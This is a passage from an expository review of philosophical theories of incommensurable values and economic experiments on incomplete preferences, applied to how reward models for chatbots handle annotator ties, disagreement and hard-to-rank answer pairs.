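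It is less clear what rough equality is. Parfit denied that it was a kind of vagueness or ignorance, and wrote that such imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". Nien-hê Hsieh points out that its definition needs a third item, the slightly better one, whereas "better" and "equally good" relate just two. Chang reads Parfit as giving each of the usual three relations a precise and a rough version, but other readings are possible. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, complain that Parfit's notion lacked structure. This matters in practice because a developer could add a "roughly equal" button to an annotation screen, but it would not be obvious how to combine the resulting labels.

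### Parity

Chang thinks that many hard cases involve a fourth relation, parity, which is as basic as "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". Two options on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equally good. The case for parity rests on the *chaining argument*.

Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity even if neither was more creative and they were not equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang claims that a small change in one respect cannot make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. If so, Mozart must also be comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, then with the next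 one, and so on up to Michelangelo. And if Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but neither was more creative and they were not equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them.

Chang accepts that the claim about small changes is not true of every comparison. Suppose we can never weigh one person's well-being against another's, so one situation is better than another only if someone is better off in it and no one is worse off. If two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one situation, and 9 and 10 in another, the situations are incomparable. Raising the first person from 9 to 10 in the second situation gives 10 and 10, which is better than 10 and 9, so a one-point change is enough to make the situations comparable. Chang therefore limits the claim to comparisons in which we can balance one respect against another, as we do with salary and working conditions.

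The main criticism is that the chain resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap seems to leave a heap, but if this were always true, a single grain would be a heap. Chang replies that "comparable" isn't vague in the way that "heap" is, because two things either can be compared or can't. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails and that the chain argument seems sound only because "comparable" is vague. If so, comparability with Mozart could fade out somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo without a sharp break at any step, and Mozart's being comparable with a terrible sculptor would be little evidence that he is comparable with Michelangelo.

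The argument does establish the weaker claim that working in different arts does not by itself make two artists incomparable, since Mozart was obviously more creative than Talentlessi.

### Incomparability

Raz held that in the hard cases neither option is better, the two are not equal, and there is no fourth relation between them. This is the most direct reading of the small-improvement argument. Whether his view really differs from Chang's depends partly on definitions, since Chang distinguishes "incomparable" from "incommensurable" and Raz did not. The small-improvement argument cannot show that two options are incomparable in Chang's stricter sense.

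Raz also had an argument that does not involve small improvements. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought this was because refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being a companion. Someone who does weigh them may have a good life, but cannot have that kind of relationship. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would imply that anyone who took the money was acting against reason.

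Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. The example also covers only certain goods. It helps explain why people refuse some trades, but an annotator who cannot rank two replies to a cancer patient has tried to compare them and found no answer.

The difference between parity and incomparability matters less for reward modelling than for ethics, because completeness fails on both views and a single score therefore misrepresents the pair. The difference matters more for deciding what to do next, because Chang thinks that a choice can be justified only between comparable options.

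### When either preference is permissible

Wlodek Rabinowicz, building on work by Joshua Gert, explains these relations through the preferences a person may rationally have. One option is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it. Two options are equally good if everyone is rationally required to be indifferent between them. Two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other.

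Suppose there are just two permissible rankings of the replies to the cancer patient, where A is the blunt answer, A+ is the blunt answer with the nurse's phone number, and B is the gentle answer:

- Information first: A+, then A, then B.
- Comfort first: B, then A+, then A.

Both rankings place A+ above A, so A+ is better than A. They disagree about A and B, so neither is better than the other, and the same is true of A+ and B. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and it comes from two ordinary rankings, each complete and transitive, without vagueness or a new relation.

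Rabinowicz's account allows for more than four relations. A person can prefer the first of two options, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have none of these attitudes. Each of these four responses is either permissible or not, and at least one must be. That gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations, although he grants that some may never occur.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, add that commensurability comes in degrees. If A ranks above B in nearly all the permissible rankings, A is "almost better" than B. Unlike "better", this relation can form a cycle. For example, suppose there are ten answers and ten permissible rankings, each formed from the previous one by moving the top answer to the bottom. Each answer in the first ranking then ranks above the one after it in nine of the ten rankings, and the last answer ranks above the first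 in nine as well.

Dorr and colleagues raise an objection to Rabinowicz's definitions. Suppose it is permissible to prefer A to B or to be indifferent between them, but not to prefer B. They point out that A is then at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A, but A still isn't better, because no one is required to prefer it. Most people would say that meeting the first two conditions is just what "better" means. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept the result. Gustafsson has argued that if Chang's reasoning works for values, it should also work for preferences, which would then need a fourth relation of their own. Rabinowicz's account also does not specify which preferences are permissible. Someone who thinks that every patient deserves the truth at once will say that only the first of the two rankings is permissible.

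### What a faithful model would need

Each view suggests a different way to represent the blunt and gentle answers.

| View | How the two answers compare | What a faithful model would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but we don't know which | One score for each answer, with uncertainty about it |
| Complete by logic | One is at least as good, but perhaps not definitely | A score for each admissible meaning of "better" |
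| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | A set of admissible scores |
| Rough equality | Neither is better, and they are imprecisely equal | A partial ranking that marks rough equality |
| Parity | Neither is better, and they are on a par | A partial ranking that marks parity |
| Incomparability | None of the usual relations holds | A partial ranking with gaps |
| Permissible preference | Either preference is permissible | A set of permissible rankings |

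The ignorance view gives current practice the most support. If each answer has a true score that we don't know, it is reasonable to average over the possible scores, which gives a single number. Averaging is harder to defend on the vagueness and permissible-preference views, because on those views there is no true score to estimate. The average would be just one more admissible score or permissible ranking, and we would have no special reason to treat it as the right one.

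Adding an error bar to the single score would not let it represent parity. Suppose each option has a range of values, and one option counts as better only if its whole range lies above the other's. Suppose also that the lawyer and the clarinettist each get a raise that makes their career better than it was. If the range for the original musical career reaches at least as high as the range for the original legal career, then the musical career with the raise lies wholly above both. If the legal range reaches higher, the same is true of the legal career with the raise. Either way, one of the raises settles the choice, but in the example neither does. Chang proves in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of this kind are incompatible with parity. The scores with a threshold in the last section have the same limitation.

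A set of scores avoids the problem. One score in the set can put both legal careers above both musical ones and another can do the reverse, while both put each career higher with a raise than without it. If one option is better than another only when it is higher on every score in the set, the ranking is partial. A set of admissible scores and a set of permissible rankings can therefore produce the same partial ranking, even though Broome would say it is indeterminate which career is better and Rabinowicz would say that neither is.

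A developer therefore doesn't need to settle the philosophical dispute to see that, on any of these views, a single score for a hard pair is too definite if it comes with no sign of uncertainty or of other admissible scores.

### Could choices decide between the views?

People's choices can be evidence against some models. Suppose people nearly always prefer a legal career with a raise to the same career without it, and likewise for a musical career, but split evenly between the legal and musical careers whichever one has the raise. Giving each option a single score can't explain this if an even split means that the two scores are equal or within some threshold of each other.

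But this would not show that the careers are incommensurable, because participants who disagreed with one another could produce the same totals. A researcher would need at least repeated choices by the same person. Even then, Dorr and colleagues could say that the person used a coarse standard to compare law with music and a fine one to compare two salaries.

A more basic difficulty, according to Wang, is that economists who infer preferences from choices usually assume completeness from the start. If someone takes three apples and four oranges instead of one apple and seven oranges, economists conclude that this person likes the first bundle at least as much as the second. But the person may have had no preference and chosen only because they had to take something.

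The ignorance view is the easiest to test. Researchers could give people more facts, more time or direct experience of the options, and see whether the even splits disappear. If the splits disappeared, ignorance would be the likely cause. Splits that remained would make the view less plausible but wouldn't refute it, since some of the missing knowledge may be impossible to get.

Choices do little to distinguish the remaining explanations. Vagueness, rough equality, parity and incomparability all lead us to expect hesitation, inconsistent answers and indifference to small improvements. They differ on whether "neither is better" is true or merely not false, and on whether any further relation holds between the options. Those questions depend on arguments about language, logic and reasons for action.

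The permissible-preference view has a different problem, which is that choices show which preferences people have but not which preferences are permissible. If 95 of 100 annotators choose the gentle answer, the other five may be making a mistake, or they may reasonably be giving more weight to honesty. A developer could learn more by asking the 95 whether it would be a mistake to prefer the blunt answer, although their replies would only be opinions about what is permissible.

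## What happens when people must choose between options they cannot rank?

People who cannot rank two options still pick one, and if the same question comes up again they may pick the other. Someone who sees only the choices could mistake this for carelessness or a weak preference. Economists have designed experiments to distinguish these explanations from an inability to rank. About 40% of participants in one experiment and 50% in another behaved as if they could not rank some of the options.

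### A changing weight looks like noise

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyzes what an observer sees when people are forced to choose. Suppose an annotator has two utility functions, one for how well an answer informs and one for how well it comforts. They consider one answer better only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one, a condition known as *Pareto dominance*. If each answer scores higher on one utility, the annotator finds the answers incommensurable.

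The annotator must still choose an answer, so they combine the two utilities into one number, w times the first plus (1 − w) times the second. This is called *scalarisation*. The annotator has no settled view of how much each utility should count, so w takes a new random value at every choice. Its average is t, and a second parameter, s, controls how tightly the values cluster around t. Nothing else is random, and the annotator knows exactly how well each answer informs and comforts.

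Let d₁ be the lead of answer x over answer y on the first utility, and d₂ its lead on the second, which is negative if x is behind. When s is large, the chance that the annotator chooses x is approximately

P(x over y) = Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) )

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z, and τ = √(t(1 − t)/s) measures how much the weight varies. The top of the fraction is the gap between the answers at the average weight, and the bottom is how much that gap changes as the weight varies.

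Suppose the average weight on informing is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, which corresponds to an s of 25. Response x scores 4 for informing and 1 for comforting, while y scores 1 for informing and 3 for comforting. Then d₁ is 3 and d₂ is −2, so the average gap is 0.5. The denominator is 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, so the fraction equals 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84. The annotator chooses x 84% of the time, and chooses y whenever the weight on informing drops below 0.4.

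Now suppose x scores 2 on both utilities and y scores 1.5 on both. The average gap is still 0.5, but x leads by 0.5 whatever the weight is, so the annotator always chooses x. Of the two pairs, only the one with a trade-off produces inconsistent choices.

The same formula passes the small-improvement test that the Bradley-Terry model failed. Let A score 4 and 1, and B score 1 and 4, so that the annotator chooses each half the time. Let A+ be A with 0.2 added to each score. The annotator always chooses A+ over A, but chooses A+ over B only 63% of the time.

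Benavoli and colleagues contrast this annotator with someone who has a single utility and wavers when options are too close in value to tell apart. The annotator with two utilities can waver between answers that are far apart in value, as long as each answer is better on one of the utilities. In both cases the choices look "bounded-rational", economists' term for reasoning well within limits. Wang objects to economists applying the term to incomplete preferences in general, because it suggests a flaw or a lack of information.

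The proof applies to only one way of making forced choices. Someone who has a complete ranking at every moment, but whose priorities shift between morning and afternoon, would produce the same percentages. People may also choose in two stages, first discarding any option that another one beats and then using a secondary criterion to pick from the rest. If an annotator's secondary criterion were always to take the shorter answer, their choices would be consistent, and a reward model would learn that shorter answers are better. Forced choices between incommensurable answers can therefore be consistent, and these may be harder to detect than noisy ones.

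Benavoli and colleagues also study an assistant that can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who can switch it off. They prove that if a rational person looks erratic because they are forced to choose between options they cannot rank, an assistant that is certain of that person's utility never does best by deferring. They also prove that if the person can leave those options unranked, neither acting at once nor doing nothing beats deferring on both utilities.

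They conclude that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start" because annotators have to choose. How serious the flaw is depends on how often people face pairs of options they cannot rank, which we cannot learn from a proof.

### Paying to put off the choice

A forced choice doesn't show whether someone had a preference, so Eric Danan let people wait. *Dissertation Abstract* (Danan, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. They could commit in the first of two sessions or postpone the choice to the second.

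Someone who was merely indifferent might also postpone, since they would lose nothing by waiting. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) therefore added a small bonus for committing at once. An indifferent person should take the bonus, so anyone who still waited had a reason other than indifference. In *Are preferences complete?*, they report that preferences were "significantly incomplete" by this measure.

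The test separates incompleteness from indifference well, but less well from uncertainty. Someone who expects to learn more before the second session has a good reason to wait even if one option is already better for them. Someone who is sure that more thought won't help has no reason to give up the bonus, however incommensurable the options are. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, make the related criticism that the test works only if people with incomplete preferences also like to keep their options open.

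Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2014), in *Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, used real goods instead of lotteries. One group had to choose every time, and another could pay a small cost to defer. When people in the second group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than the first group's. We would expect this if forcing people to make hard choices adds noise, though part of the improvement may come from people skipping questions they would have answered badly.

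### Asking for a coin flip

Cettolin and Riedl gave people another way to avoid choosing. Participants chose between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out. They knew the mix in the first urn but not in the second. Over 21 questions, the number of balls of one colour in the first urn fell from 100 to zero, five at a time. In each question, participants could pick either urn or tick a middle option, which left the choice to a fair coin flip.

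This is a small-improvement test with 21 steps. Someone with complete preferences might be indifferent at one mix, but five more winning balls should then make the first urn better. Standard theories of complete preferences therefore predict that people will ask for the coin flip at most once.

Cettolin and Riedl analysed 35 of the 55 participants, leaving out those who had made plainly bad choices at either end of the list. Among the 35, 23% never asked for the coin flip, 29% asked once, and 48% asked at least twice. Most of those who asked repeatedly did so in consecutive questions, as we would expect if they could not rank a range of mixes against the unknown urn.

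Two further experiments make carelessness an unlikely explanation. In one, a certain €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and 90% of the 40 participants analysed asked for the coin flip at most once. In the other, the prize for the unknown urn rose to €20. Participants still asked for the coin flip repeatedly, but their requests shifted to choices where the known urn offered better odds, which would not have happened if they were just ticking boxes in the middle of the page.

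However, people can also choose a coin flip because they like to randomise. Several economists, including Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, have studied whether people do, and in this experiment randomising also spreads the risk between a known urn and an unknown one. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a further test to separate a liking for randomising from incomplete preferences. About half of all participants made choices that did not fit the standard theories. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both descriptions. The clear cases of incompleteness were therefore perhaps a quarter of all participants.

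The two motives may also be connected. In *Measuring subjective decision confidence*, Arts, Ong and Qiu (2023) let people set the odds of receiving a lottery or a sure payment. The odds people chose matched how confident they said they were in choosing between the two. *Difficult Decisions* describes an experiment on choices under uncertainty that could rule out very general kinds of complete preferences. In it, behaviour that pointed to incomplete preferences tended to go with deliberate randomising. If people randomise because they cannot rank the options, a taste for coin flips partly results from incomplete preferences and is not a rival explanation.

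The urn results are also hard to apply to chatbots because the participants were only missing a fact. They could have ranked the two urns immediately if they had been allowed to count the balls. They were more like the annotator who does not know whether a survival figure is current than the one who is torn between honesty and kindness.

### Offering "I don't know"

The simplest way to find out whether people can rank two options is to ask them. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*) recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

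Participants had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers told them that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and use those tastes to pick a gamble for them in a question they would never see. The algorithm would ignore any question they answered with "I don't know", so they gained by giving this answer when they thought a choice would misrepresent their tastes.

Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but only about 3% of all comparisons received that answer. Even the participants who used it did so only about three times in 50 questions on average.

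People used "I don't know" differently from "the same". When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. With different gambles, people tended to answer "the same" when the payoffs were close and "I don't know" when they were further apart. For comparisons with the $2-or-$14 gamble, the average distance between the payoffs was 5.96 for "the same" and 9.20 for "I don't know". This fits the changing-weight formula, in which a person wavers more as the trade-off grows. Other checks were less useful. Both answers fell between clear wins and clear losses about equally often, and people took less than two seconds longer to answer "I don't know" than to give a clear preference, a difference that could be chance.

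Nielsen and Rigotti also tested whether people say "I don't know" only because they lack facts. They told about 300 new participants the exact odds, one in three for half of them and one in two for the rest. If unknown odds had been the problem, "I don't know" should have become much rarer, but 37% still used it at least once. They conclude that most of these people were unsure of their tastes, in this case how much risk they were willing to take.

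People who answer "I don't know" may still have a preference they haven't discovered. When the researchers asked people why they had given that answer, 75% said they did not know which gamble they preferred, and only 17% said they did not know how to compare them. People also give this answer when they lack information. In another version, with 200 participants, two gambles each paid $14 in one case and a different, undisclosed amount in the other, and 36% said they didn't know. A developer who added an "I don't know" button to an annotation screen would record these different difficulties under one label.

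### Asking the same person twice

Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also answered the same questions in a version where they had to choose one of the two gambles. Where they had given a clear preference with other answers available, they chose the opposite gamble 14% of the time in this version, and 95% of participants did so at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as a sign of incomplete preferences that people do not notice in themselves.

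The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each participant stated a clear preference in roughly 45 comparisons. Someone with complete preferences who slipped on one question in twenty would have a 90% chance of at least one reversal. The pattern of reversals is better evidence. They were most common on the questions that other participants most often answered with "I don't know", and random slips would not cluster in this way.

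According to Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), many studies show that people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice again, and researchers often treat this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. The changes could reflect instability alone, since a person whose tastes change can still have a complete ranking each time they choose.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one that drew on stored facts about them and one that did not. The researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, so few should have been near-copies. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

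| First judgment | Chose the same side again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People flipping coins would choose the same side about half the time, so the "slightly better" judgments were barely more stable than guesses. But the samples are small, and the 15-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Switching to the scale's "about the same" option also counted as a change, so some of the 24 changes may not have been full reversals.

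Even a large study of this design could not show what kind of instability it had found. Leaving ties aside, if people had a favourite in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, they would make the same choice twice on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). But the result would also be 68% if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%. Asking four times would help separate the two cases, because people with a mild preference on every pair would split two against two on 15% of pairs, compared with 24% for people with no preference on most pairs. A few hundred pairs would be enough to show the difference, provided people did not remember their earlier answers.

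The researchers left out the unstable labels, training and testing their model on only the 291 of 821 usable judgments that showed a clear preference. This is sensible if the aim is to predict clear preferences. But it also removes most of the pairs that people may have been unable to rank, and a reward model trained on the remaining pairs will still score every answer, including the kinds it never saw compared.

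Experiments with gambles may understate the problem for chatbots. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well when the options are simple, which counts against the harshest reading of Benavoli and colleagues' verdict. But they expect preferences to be less complete when the options are complex, and two replies to a cancer patient differ in many more ways than two pairs of dollar amounts.

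### Telling the four kinds of even split apart

Three further observations would usually show which of the four situations lies behind an even split between the blunt and the gentle answer.

| Reason for the split | Same person asked again | One answer slightly improved | Missing facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Often switches | Improved answer wins | Split remains |
| Incommensurable | Often switches | Split mostly remains | Split remains |
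| Uncertain | Often switches | Split mostly remains | Split shrinks |
| Annotators disagree | Picks the same side | Split mostly remains | Split mostly remains |

The first step is to show each annotator the same pair several times, which identifies disagreement between people. If half the annotators choose the blunt answer every time and the other half choose the gentle one every time, they disagree with each other, but none of them is torn. The exception is an annotator who is torn but chooses consistently out of habit, such as by always picking the shorter answer. To catch this, a developer could change the length of the answers without changing their content and see whether the annotator's choices change too.

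If individuals do switch between the answers, the developer can test whether the answers are equally good by slightly improving each in turn, as with the raises for the lawyer and the clarinettist. Annotators should nearly always choose the improved answer over its original. If their choices between the two answers stay split whichever one is improved, neither a tie nor a small, unnoticed lead explains the split.

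Giving annotators new facts then helps to separate uncertainty from incommensurability. If most annotators choose the blunt answer once they learn that this patient has asked for the truth, they had been uncertain, at least about this patient. Whether annotators would pay to postpone the choice is a less useful test here, since both those who are uncertain and those who find the options incommensurable may want more time.

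A standard preference dataset has none of these observations. Most pairs appear only once, so the dataset doesn't show whether the annotator would choose the same way again. It also has no slightly improved versions of the options, and no judgments made before and after learning a fact. Some datasets record how strong a preference is, but "slightly better" could come from someone who sees one small difference or from someone who sees two large differences that nearly cancel out.

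Collecting the missing observations would be expensive. Testing one pair along with an improved version of each option takes five comparisons. Repeating each comparison four times makes 20 judgments from one annotator, even before the annotator receives any new facts. A developer could afford this only for a sample of pairs, perhaps starting with those on which annotators had already changed their minds.

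## What does disagreement between annotators show?

Disagreement between annotators mostly shows that they want different things from an answer or read the task differently. It is weak evidence that two answers are incommensurable. Annotators may disagree even if each of them can rank every pair, and they may happen to choose the same answer when none of them can rank the pair.

### How often annotators disagree

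Most preference data can't show disagreement between annotators because only one person labels each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual labels from two datasets that collected several labels per pair.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotators diverge | 39% | 24% |
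| Strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless each of them either called it a tie or had only a slight preference. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

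MultiPref's annotators compared the two answers directly and could mark them as tied. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues used the difference between the scores as the preference. Scoring both answers ranks them, so HelpSteer2 can record disagreement between complete rankings but not an annotator's failure to rank.

The choice of annotators matters too. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts labeled each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts gave the same label as each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and preferred opposite responses on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs.

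The 9.2% disagreement between experts and crowd workers could come from guessing, so it doesn't prove that the two groups want different things. If all four people guessed and happened to agree within each group, the groups would name opposite winners half the time, so guessing on about 18% of the 2,885 pairs would be enough to produce that figure.

The crowd and the experts ranked the six chatbots in the dataset in the same order, because most of the differences between their labels cancelled out. With ten chatbots, Jha estimates an 86% chance of at least one difference between their rankings. Reward models train on the individual labels, before any differences cancel out, but Jha did not test how this affects them. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't avoid the choice between groups, because all three judges Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to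 6.9 percentage points.

### What they disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by apparent cause. A pair could have several causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt leaves the task unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
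| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

For example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and preferring either answer doesn't seem like a mistake.

These percentages are rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset and tested them on 50 more, where their own agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). They also inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators to explain their choices.

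Jha's results count against the simpler explanation that people disagree mainly when two answers are about equally good. If that were the main cause, disagreement should be rarer when one answer comes from a much better chatbot. Jha found that the expert and crowd labels differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched chatbots and 51% of pairs from the most unequal ones. However, a better chatbot can still write the worse answer, and the exact figures depend on how ties within each group are broken.

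### Pooling people with different aims

Combining these labels in one reward model amounts to holding an election. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or aim. The paper proves that if people compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the answers by *Borda count*. In an election, this rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. A reward model that follows it ranks answers by the share of their comparisons that they win.

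The result can differ from the ranking by average benefit. Here is one of their examples, recast as ten people who each value three answers:

| Answer | Six people | Three people | One person | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

X has by far the highest average. Six of the ten people prefer X to Y, and six prefer X to Z. But nine prefer Y to Z, so Y wins the most comparisons overall and the reward model ranks it first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failing of the Borda count, which can fail to rank first an option that beats every rival head to head. The order of X and Y also depends on Z, because X would have come first if people had compared only X and Y.

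More data would not solve the problem. Suppose half of all patients value the gentle answer 3 points above the blunt one and the other half value it 1 point below. On average, gentle leads by 1. Now suppose the first half value it only 1 point above and the second half 3 points below, so that blunt leads by 1. In both populations, half the patients prefer each answer, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a pair of populations like this to prove that comparisons alone cannot always reveal which answer has the higher average. They also show that the ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average when people's values scatter in the same way around every answer's average.

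The Borda count at least respects unanimity, so if every annotator ranks A+ above A, the fitted model does too. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee can fail when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. Such a model can score A above A+ even though every annotator prefers A+, which violates Aumann's modest standard. Training a large reward model usually adjusts the features as well, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

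### Reward models miss the disagreement

In theory, a reward model should give nearly equal scores to two answers that divide annotators evenly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs the models had not seen. They trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, using either the majority label or every annotator's label, and measured how strongly each model favoured its preferred answer.

On MultiPref, the reward model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and 66% when most annotators judged the pair a tie. Training on every label lowered these averages to 67% and 58%. With both training methods, this probability was about as high on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

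A second type of model was trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores. With combined labels, the average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 when there were strong preferences on both sides. Perhaps the most divisive pairs differ in obvious ways, such as length, and the model has learned what most people prefer.

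The size of the lead therefore can't identify divisive pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a test rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5, and treating a small lead as a sign of disagreement scored between 0.44 and 0.49. AI judges did no better at detecting disagreement. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 74% of divisive pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

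### Predicting a spread as well as a score

One remedy is to have the reward model predict how much people's opinions of an answer vary. Zhang and colleagues give each answer a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation, instead of a single score. The label for a pair of answers depends on the difference between two scores, one drawn from each curve. A difference under 0.5 is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything above that is a strong preference.

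Suppose two answers have the same mean. If the difference between draws has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call a tie, 23% will strongly prefer one answer, and another 23% will strongly prefer the other. With a single score for each answer, both pairs would appear equally close.

On MultiPref, this model raised AUROC from 0.458 to 0.615 and predicted annotators' choices as accurately as before. On HelpSteer2, the best model predicts the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5. It raised AUROC by 0.16, to 0.648, but predicted annotators' choices slightly less accurately. These are real improvements, but a detector that orders two pairs correctly 65% of the time is still poor. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a model that also predicts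 a probability for every rating. Its predictions can have two peaks, one for people who love an answer and one for people who hate it, which a bell curve cannot show.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier used the predicted spread of scores to detect conflicting aims. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, with half the labels based on helpfulness and half on avoiding harm. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. Predicting a distribution of scores for each reply and judging replies by the low end of that distribution cut this to 13%. This method lowered the scores of harmful replies the most because annotators' opinions of them varied widely.

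But pairwise choices alone cannot determine the size of the spread. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the predicted choices unchanged. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) solve this by also asking whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 2, an answer with an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

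With MultiPref data and a small language model, this raised accuracy on one standard benchmark to between 78% and 82%, compared with 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry remained ahead on another benchmark, PPE-P. But the bar labels came from other reward models and AI judges, which gave each answer one overall score. The model can learn from those labels how good an answer is, but they contain no direct information about how much people disagree over it.

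Even a correct spread would not let these models represent incommensurable answers, for much the same reason that a range of values cannot represent parity. Suppose annotators split evenly between the blunt answer A and the gentle answer B, and 75% prefer an improved version of each to its original. In these models, the answer with the larger spread needs the larger improvement to win 75% of the time, and that improvement is enough for its improved version to beat the other original at least as often. But if A and B are incommensurable, annotators should still split almost evenly between that improved version and the other original.

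The calculation assumes that an improvement leaves the spread unchanged and that the model draws each answer's value separately. The second assumption is the problem, because someone in the mood for bluntness will like both A and A+, but the model treats these opinions as unrelated. Zhang and colleagues allow for some correlation during training, estimated from the share of ties, but they don't use it when evaluating the model. The changing-weight formula in the last section avoids the problem by applying the same weight to both answers.

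### From disagreement to incommensurability

Annotators can disagree about a pair that none of them finds hard to rank, as the ten people valuing X, Y and Z show, and they can agree about a pair that all of them find hard. If four annotators find two answers incommensurable and each flips a coin, all four will choose the same answer one time in eight, and three of the four will agree half the time, so a majority vote would pick a winner for five such pairs in eight. If all four settle hard pairs by the same habit, they will always agree. If they all use MultiPref's tie button, the pair will count as an agreed tie.

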